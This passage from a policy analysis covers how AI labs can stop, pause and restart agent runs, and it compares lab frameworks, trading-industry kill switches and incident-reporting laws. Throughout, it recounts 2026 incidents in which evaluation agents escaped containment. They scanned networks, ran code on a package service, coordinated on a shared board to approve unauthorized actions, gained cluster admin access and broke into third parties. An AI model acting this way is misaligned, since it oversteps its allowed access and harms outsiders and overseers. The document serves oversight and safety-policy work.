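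That is a fast response, but the behavior had begun three days earlier, so responding twice as fast would have saved only half an hour.

On June 27, by contrast, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the evaluation, even though staff had discovered that agents were using the package service to reach other parts of the network. An alert about a port sweep, a search across many machines for services that accept connections, had also led staff to the agents' message board. By June 29, agents could run their own code on the package service, and they kept that ability until OpenAI took the service offline on July 5.

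OpenAI's technical report doesn't give the staff's reasons. Scanning is normal behavior in a hacking test, and as far as the staff knew, it was all happening on OpenAI's own systems. Still, a message board shared between runs that were supposed to be separate was a strong sign that the containment had failed, whatever the test was about. AISI's staff had an easier decision because they had found an attack on an outsider.

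It seems doubtful that a stop on June 27 would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the interruption after the July outage didn't prevent it. Stopping in June would have given OpenAI eight more days to investigate before the service was due for repair anyway, and the benefit would have depended on what the company required before restarting.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Under rules OpenAI published in August, the most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Anyone paged can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing when unsure reverses the default of June 27.

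Under this rule, however, the run continues while staff decide. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If notification and the decision each took the full half hour, the 200 agents would make 72,000 calls before anyone paused them. Agents can also decide faster than that. OpenAI recounts that one agent hesitated over running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued.

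For a high-risk run, a program should pause the agents as soon as a severe alert arrives, and staff should use the 30 minutes to decide whether to let them continue. The harness can pause the agents by holding each one's next tool call. At most one call per agent would then be under way when the pause took effect, for a total of at most 200 calls instead of 36,000. If the agents are isolated from one another, pausing the one that set off the alert may be enough. If they can exchange messages, the program should pause all of them.

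The word "false" also needs a definition. On June 27, one responder could have called the alert false because agents normally scan in hacking tests, while another could have called it true because the scan happened. A stricter definition would resolve this disagreement if it classed an alert as false only when the activity didn't occur or the scope statement allowed it.

OpenAI said in August that it was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short period. It said its longer-term goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

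OpenAI is also developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or evaluation. The July response shows why it wants them. After the July 19 alert, OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs fairly quickly. But it did not report shutting down all workloads using the family of research models involved until July 23, and on July 29 it shut down another version it had missed. To stop every run of a model, a company needs an up-to-date list of where the model is running.

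OpenAI is writing down who may make important decisions, including pausing or ending a run, isolating systems, telling affected outsiders, and approving a restart. Someone who has never been told they may stop an expensive training run will probably ask a manager first.

### What stock traders learned from Knight Capital

Stockbrokers needed ways to stop fast automated systems long before AI laboratories did. On August 1, 2012, a fault in the trading software of Knight Capital, a large US broker, cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

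The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that a technician installing new code on eight servers missed one, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That old code had once included a function that counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that function elsewhere and didn't retest the old code. So when the new system went live and accidentally activated the old code, the server kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

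Knight had warnings and limits, but they weren't connected to anything that could block an order. In the 90 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The account holding the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight ended up with positions worth more than $6 billion. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but the monitoring screen didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

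Knight's staff then tried to fix the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too. The SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. For anyone on call for an agent run, the most useful lesson is probably to stop the run before looking for the cause.

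The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. At that rate, Knight would still have lost about $300 million under a rule that allowed 30 minutes of investigation.

The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market. The controls must stop orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. Each broker's chief executive has to certify every year that the controls comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle a case that the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

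European Union rules on algorithmic trading, in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, also require a kill function that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Firms must also limit how many times a trading strategy can repeat. At that limit, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. The kill function can't undo completed trades, just as a stop control can't unsend an agent's messages.

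An agent run can have similar limits. The shop's policy already limits each agent to three pull requests, but this still permits 600 across the batch. If the agents normally open about 150 a night, a program could pause the batch at 300 and wait for a person. The system that forwards the requests has to enforce the limit, since Knight's experience suggests that only displaying it on a screen does little.

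The comparison with trading is limited because a broker can measure most of its risk in dollars and shares, while an agent can do serious harm with one request. Mythos 5 needed to upload only one malicious package, which no sensible limit on the number of uploads would have caught. Volume limits are good at stopping a run that is out of control, but they don't replace a monitor that checks what each action does.

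### One person to stop, two to restart

One authorized person should be able to stop a run, but restarting it after a real problem should require two. A mistaken stop usually just wastes some computing time, while a mistaken decision to continue may irreversibly harm a stranger. Requiring a second person would also delay the stop. If it took ten minutes to wake somebody up, the 200 agents would make another 12,000 calls. A restart can usually wait for a second opinion.

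One objection to automatic pauses is that most alerts will be false. Suppose each pause costs $500 in idle machines and staff time, and 19 out of 20 severe alerts are false. The company then spends $10,000 on pauses for every real problem it catches. That is well worth it if the real problem is a break-in at another company, but not if the worst likely outcome is an untidy pull request. Automatic pauses therefore make more sense for the forty-copy hacking test than for the shop's agents, where a message to the run's owner may be enough for most alerts.

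That sum omits some harms, such as staff learning to ignore alarms. A test can also be spoiled if its target shuts down during a long pause. Stopping an agent halfway through a database update can cause damage. For runs like that, the settings file should specify how to leave the system in a usable state, and the person on call should know whether the stop does this automatically.

A strict restart procedure could make people more reluctant to stop a run. If every stop led to a two-week review, someone with a doubtful alert at night would be tempted to wait. This is a serious weakness in the rule that one person can stop a run but two must agree to restart it. The best fix is probably to let one person from outside the team restart the run within the hour, once they have confirmed from the records that the alert was false. Nobody should be penalized for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

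After a real problem, the two approvers should find out what the agents did, what they left behind, and why the repair will hold against the same model. The last question is the hardest to answer, as OpenAI's short-lived repairs in July showed.

AISI's restart is a better model. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to live monitoring, tighter controls on internet access, and a review of how it designs evaluations and their environments. On October 1, about nine weeks after the alert, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most evaluation activity. Publishing the conditions in advance was wise because public conditions are harder to relax when a deadline approaches. But nine weeks is a long time for an institute whose job is to test new models, and few companies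 would accept such a delay without outside pressure.

OpenAI also became more cautious after July. It now decides on restarts one workload at a time, and it didn't automatically clear even its lower-risk cyber evaluations to resume. In late August, it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to check the models' behavior and its new safeguards.

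### Permission that runs out by itself

All of these stops require a person or program to act. With automatic expiry, the run loses its access unless something renews it. For example, the vault could issue each of the shop's agents a credential that lasts 15 minutes. Before issuing the next one, it would check that the run still has approval and that nobody has paused it. If the stop button failed, the old credentials would still expire within 15 minutes.

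A long run could also require the person on call to confirm at the start of each shift that they are watching it. If the next person doesn't confirm, the harness would pause the agents, so a missed handover can't leave the run unattended overnight.

*Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government published on November 12, 2026, recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. By contrast, OpenAI says that on July 9 the agents in its incident obtained one-year access tokens for the package service. Any token overlooked in the cleanup would have kept working until the following summer.

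Expiry is only a backup. In 15 minutes the 200 agents could still make 18,000 calls, and a shorter expiry period would cause more trouble whenever the vault was slow or briefly unavailable. Expiry also doesn't affect credentials that an agent finds or creates for itself.

### Practicing the stop

Under the Australian guidance, organizations should also test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test. A simple drill could run 20 agents on harmless tasks in a sealed copy of the environment. The organizers would give the agents working credentials for a practice website and start a small program on a second machine, as an agent might. Then they would set off a severe alert without telling the person on call when to expect it.

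Suppose that in a drill the person answers after 4 minutes and cuts off the model after 6. The last sandbox shuts down after 9 minutes, but the practice website keeps accepting one of the credentials until minute 21, and the program on the second machine is still running the next morning. If the team hadn't checked the credentials and the second machine, it might have reported a stop time of 6 minutes.

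A drill should also test whether the stop control works when the agents have gained control of part of the system. On July 19, OpenAI's agents got administrator access to a research cluster. If an operator's only stop control sends its commands through a cluster, agents with administrator access to that cluster might be able to block the commands. The organizers can simulate this by switching off the cluster's normal controls and asking the person on call to stop the run another way.

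On-call staff need to practice deciding when to stop a run as much as they need to practice stopping it. Organizers could show them the facts that OpenAI's responders had on June 27, with the names changed, and ask whether they would pause the run. If half of them would let it continue, the written rule isn't clear enough. This exercise is worth repeating when new people join the rota, and the technical drill is worth repeating whenever the harness or the network changes. A change can break a stop mechanism unnoticed, as happened at Knight, where old code lost its ability to stop in 2005 and nobody found out until 2012.

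Drills also carry some risk. In October 2011, ten months before its much larger loss, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and the SEC puts the loss at nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added a check of the test data to its checklist, but it didn't consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

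## What do lab policies, standards and laws already require?

No US law requires an AI executive to certify agent runs the way a stockbroker's chief executive must certify trading controls. Most of the approval steps that AI companies follow are voluntary commitments, and most of those concern whether to use a model at all, which companies decide far less often than whether to start a run.

### Who decides at Anthropic

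Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the version that took effect on July 8, the main document is a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months to explain why it thinks its models' benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and any plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks.

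Anthropic's reports cover all its released models and some that it uses only internally. An internal model must be included if it does large-scale research with full autonomy, or if Anthropic decides that it poses a much greater risk of sabotage, or of speeding up research dangerously, than the models in earlier reports. If Anthropic makes that decision between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis and can use the model in the meantime. OpenAI's agents got back online on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face within a week, so a similar episode could be over before Anthropic published its analysis.

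The policy's governance rules don't require anyone to approve individual runs. Once its models can replace its researchers, or are dramatically speeding up AI progress, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for problems. This would cover individual runs, but only after they had started. The company's August practices for cyber evaluations come closer to requiring approval before a run, because they call for someone to verify the sandbox before every evaluation.

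Anthropic can also change a safeguard it described in a Risk Report, but it must disclose noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. Readers may therefore not learn that a control was weakened until months after the first run affected.

### What a company-wide report can miss

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, assessed the company's activities as a whole. It rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible", based mainly on Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of that model had broken into third-party systems in January, but nobody at Anthropic found out until August. The break-in shows that a company-wide report is limited by what the company knows about its own runs. It doesn't disprove the rating, which concerned tampering that could make a later catastrophe more likely.

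Anthropic's next assessment, the *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), reported that staff used Claude Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent, in some cases without frequent human involvement. The model couldn't manage access controls, but Anthropic concluded that limited permissions alone couldn't rule out any of the six kinds of harm it examined, including the model copying itself out of the company. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged them tolerable at that model's level of ability, but said the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models.

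Anthropic's 186-page August report revealed that the company had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The model scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Outsiders might not have known about the model without the report. But the report covers events only through July 15, eight days before Anthropic began the search that uncovered its first three incidents.

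### The other laboratories

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers important agents that the company uses only internally if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. An internal group of safety advisers makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Models that reach the "High" level need safeguards before release, and those that reach "Critical" also need them during development.

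In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its *Frontier Safety Framework* to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Such models need a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta doesn't release a model that reaches the "high" risk level and limits access to a core research team. If a model reaches the "critical" level, Meta stops development.

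All of these rules apply to models, so one decision can cover any number of later runs. This makes sense for dangers that come mainly from what a model knows, such as how to make a weapon. It works less well for agents because much of the danger depends on the network access and credentials a run gets, as AISI's test and the Hugging Face break-in showed. OpenAI introduced its rules for particular workloads, such as the ban on internet access for high-risk runs, only after the break-in.

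### Security standards and official guidance

NIST's catalogue of security controls already contains most of what an organization needs to control agent runs. Federal agencies must apply it to their own systems, but private companies usually don't have to unless a contract requires it. NIST sorts federal systems into low, moderate and high impact by how much harm a breach could do, and sets a baseline of controls for each level.

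The moderate and high baselines include blocking traffic by default and reviewing changes, but none of the three baselines includes dual authorization. An agency that runs an agent on a moderate-impact system must therefore block unlisted destinations, but it needs a second approver only if it decides the risk calls for one.

NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. In August 2025, it proposed adapting the catalogue to AI systems, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. In early 2026, it asked the public how to secure agents, and the draft by Booth and colleagues raised questions about identity and permissions. These documents may shape future standards, but they don't require anyone to approve a run.

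National cyber agencies have also published voluntary guidance. In December 2025, the US agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several others jointly published principles for using AI in industrial control systems, which recommend human oversight and a way for the system to fail safely. Australia's November 2026 guidance on AI testing environments is more relevant to laboratories because it covers short-lived credentials and shutdown tests.

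### What the White House has asked for

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use and makes sure they don't access systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that those controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers.

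The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

Ten days later, the administration took a firmer position. Anthropic had told the State Department on October 8 that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications. The next day, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, issued a statement. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) contains the full text.

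The task force told AI companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models, cooperate with law enforcement, repair any damage, and add concrete safeguards to prevent repeat failures. It said the process "is not optional". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

The statement doesn't cite a law or set a penalty, so it isn't clear what would happen to a company that refused. It also doesn't define an incident. If 140 of the online shop's agents try to reach a blocked website overnight, a cautious company might report 140 incidents and a less cautious one none. "Immediately" is also vague. Anthropic had discovered the visa applications in late September, so it took at least eight days to tell the State Department.

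The task force adopted its charter on October 15, giving it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Companies had a duty to report breaches and other problems before there was a regular channel for doing so, because Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, had yet to build the reporting system.

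AI companies may end up writing the detailed rules themselves. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the task force's chair, may let them set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Its members would know the technology well, but they would also want to launch their runs quickly.

### State and European law

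California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, comes closest to regulating internal approval. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they review risks and safeguards when deciding to use a model extensively inside the company, and that covers the danger of a model getting around human oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

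SB 53 also makes these frameworks legally enforceable, because a company that violates its own can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic says it addresses the law's requirements in compliance documents separate from its scaling policy, so the state may not be able to enforce the promises in that policy.

Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition includes loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, if that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The false police tip almost certainly wouldn't qualify. The Hugging Face break-in might, because the agents repeatedly got around OpenAI's network controls, but lawyers could argue about whether the agents used deception and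 whether the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which offers one way to comply, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act's duties mostly apply to models that a company offers on the EU market, so they may not cover a model used only inside the company.

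*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, notes that all three laws built on the labs' own frameworks. This helps explain why the laws, like the frameworks, focus on models and catastrophic risk. A rule for approving agent runs would probably start from the launch settings instead.

All of these reporting deadlines start when a company discovers or confirms an incident, so they don't limit how long discovery takes. Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip, and a three-day deadline would have allowed a total of 75 days. Reporting rules help other organizations respond, but they don't make a company monitor its runs, and a company that monitors less closely finds fewer incidents to report.

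The table lists the main sources and how each one bears on the controls for a run.

| Source | How binding | Approval or checks beforehand | Network limits | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Voluntary | Two executives approve risk reports on models | General security plans | Serious breaches of the policy go to the board |
| Anthropic's August practices | Requested of partners, followed internally | A sandbox check before each cyber evaluation | No internet by default | A monitor alerts a person |
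| OpenAI's August rules | Voluntary | Restarts approved one workload at a time | No internet for high-risk runs | Severe alerts page staff |
| NIST's controls | Required for federal systems | Change review at moderate and high impact, with dual authorization optional | Blocked by default at moderate and high impact | To designated authorities |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None for a run | Models shouldn't access systems in unintended ways | Auditors report to a board committee |
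| White House directive | "Not optional", but no stated penalty | None | Safeguards after an incident | Immediately |
| SB 53 | Law | A review before extensive internal use of a model | Security for unreleased models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| RAISE Act | Law, due to take effect in 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | A risk assessment before release | General security measures | 2 to 15 days |

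### Should outsiders oversee internal runs?

None of the laws or policies in the table gives anyone outside the company a say over a particular run. The first argument for giving outsiders a say is that outsiders bore the risk in the 2026 incidents without agreeing to it. The second is that an insider who approves a run may have a deadline, shares in the company, or colleagues waiting for the results.

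Competition makes this worse. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore thinks it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. An outside rule would at least delay all developers equally.

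Outsiders can also notice things that insiders miss, as when Rein and Kaufman's review found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's monitoring. They can support a lab's own findings too. AISI's researchers independently reached conclusions about Mythos 5 similar to Anthropic's.

The objection to having outsiders approve runs is that they know too little and work too slowly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers one part of Anthropic's February report. The reviewers needed a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, and they found that this part of the report relied substantially on evidence that isn't public. Someone reviewing a launch would need similar help within hours, and a lab launches far too many runs for an outside body to study individually.

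The US government doesn't seem ready for this work either. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the government's testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although the center is meant to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. An approver who answers to politicians might refuse a run, or allow a dangerous one, for political reasons.

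Federal review also comes too late to help with internal runs. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, but Fortune (2026) reports that officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. By then, a company may have been using the model as an agent for months. Expert reviewers can also make poor judgments. AISI's own agents attacked third parties, even though AISI is one of the most capable outside testers.

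These objections are convincing against having outsiders approve every run, but much weaker against outside audits, because an auditor wouldn't need to understand the research or delay any runs. The auditor could check whether each launch had the approval, isolation test and working monitor that the company's rules require. If 1% of launches had skipped a required check, a random sample of 300 launch records would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those launches.

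A random sample is far less useful for finding rare incidents. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006, and a random sample of 300 would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of them. Auditors should also review every run in the highest risk tier and every alert that staff dismissed as false.

Outside auditors need some protection from the companies that hire them. Anthropic sensibly bars its external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company and lets them publish criticism. But it requires a full external review only when a report both covers a model capable enough to automate AI research and omits information that readers need to judge the risk. It also concedes that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures for this sort of practice". The accord's third layer could create demand for such organizations if the companies let auditors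 see launch records as well as written policies.

Outside approval may still be practical for a handful of runs. If a laboratory plans ten tests a year that put a capable model with reduced safeguards on the live internet, an independent expert could spend a week reviewing each one. The laboratory would have to plan those tests further ahead, which is a modest burden when the people at risk have no other way to object.
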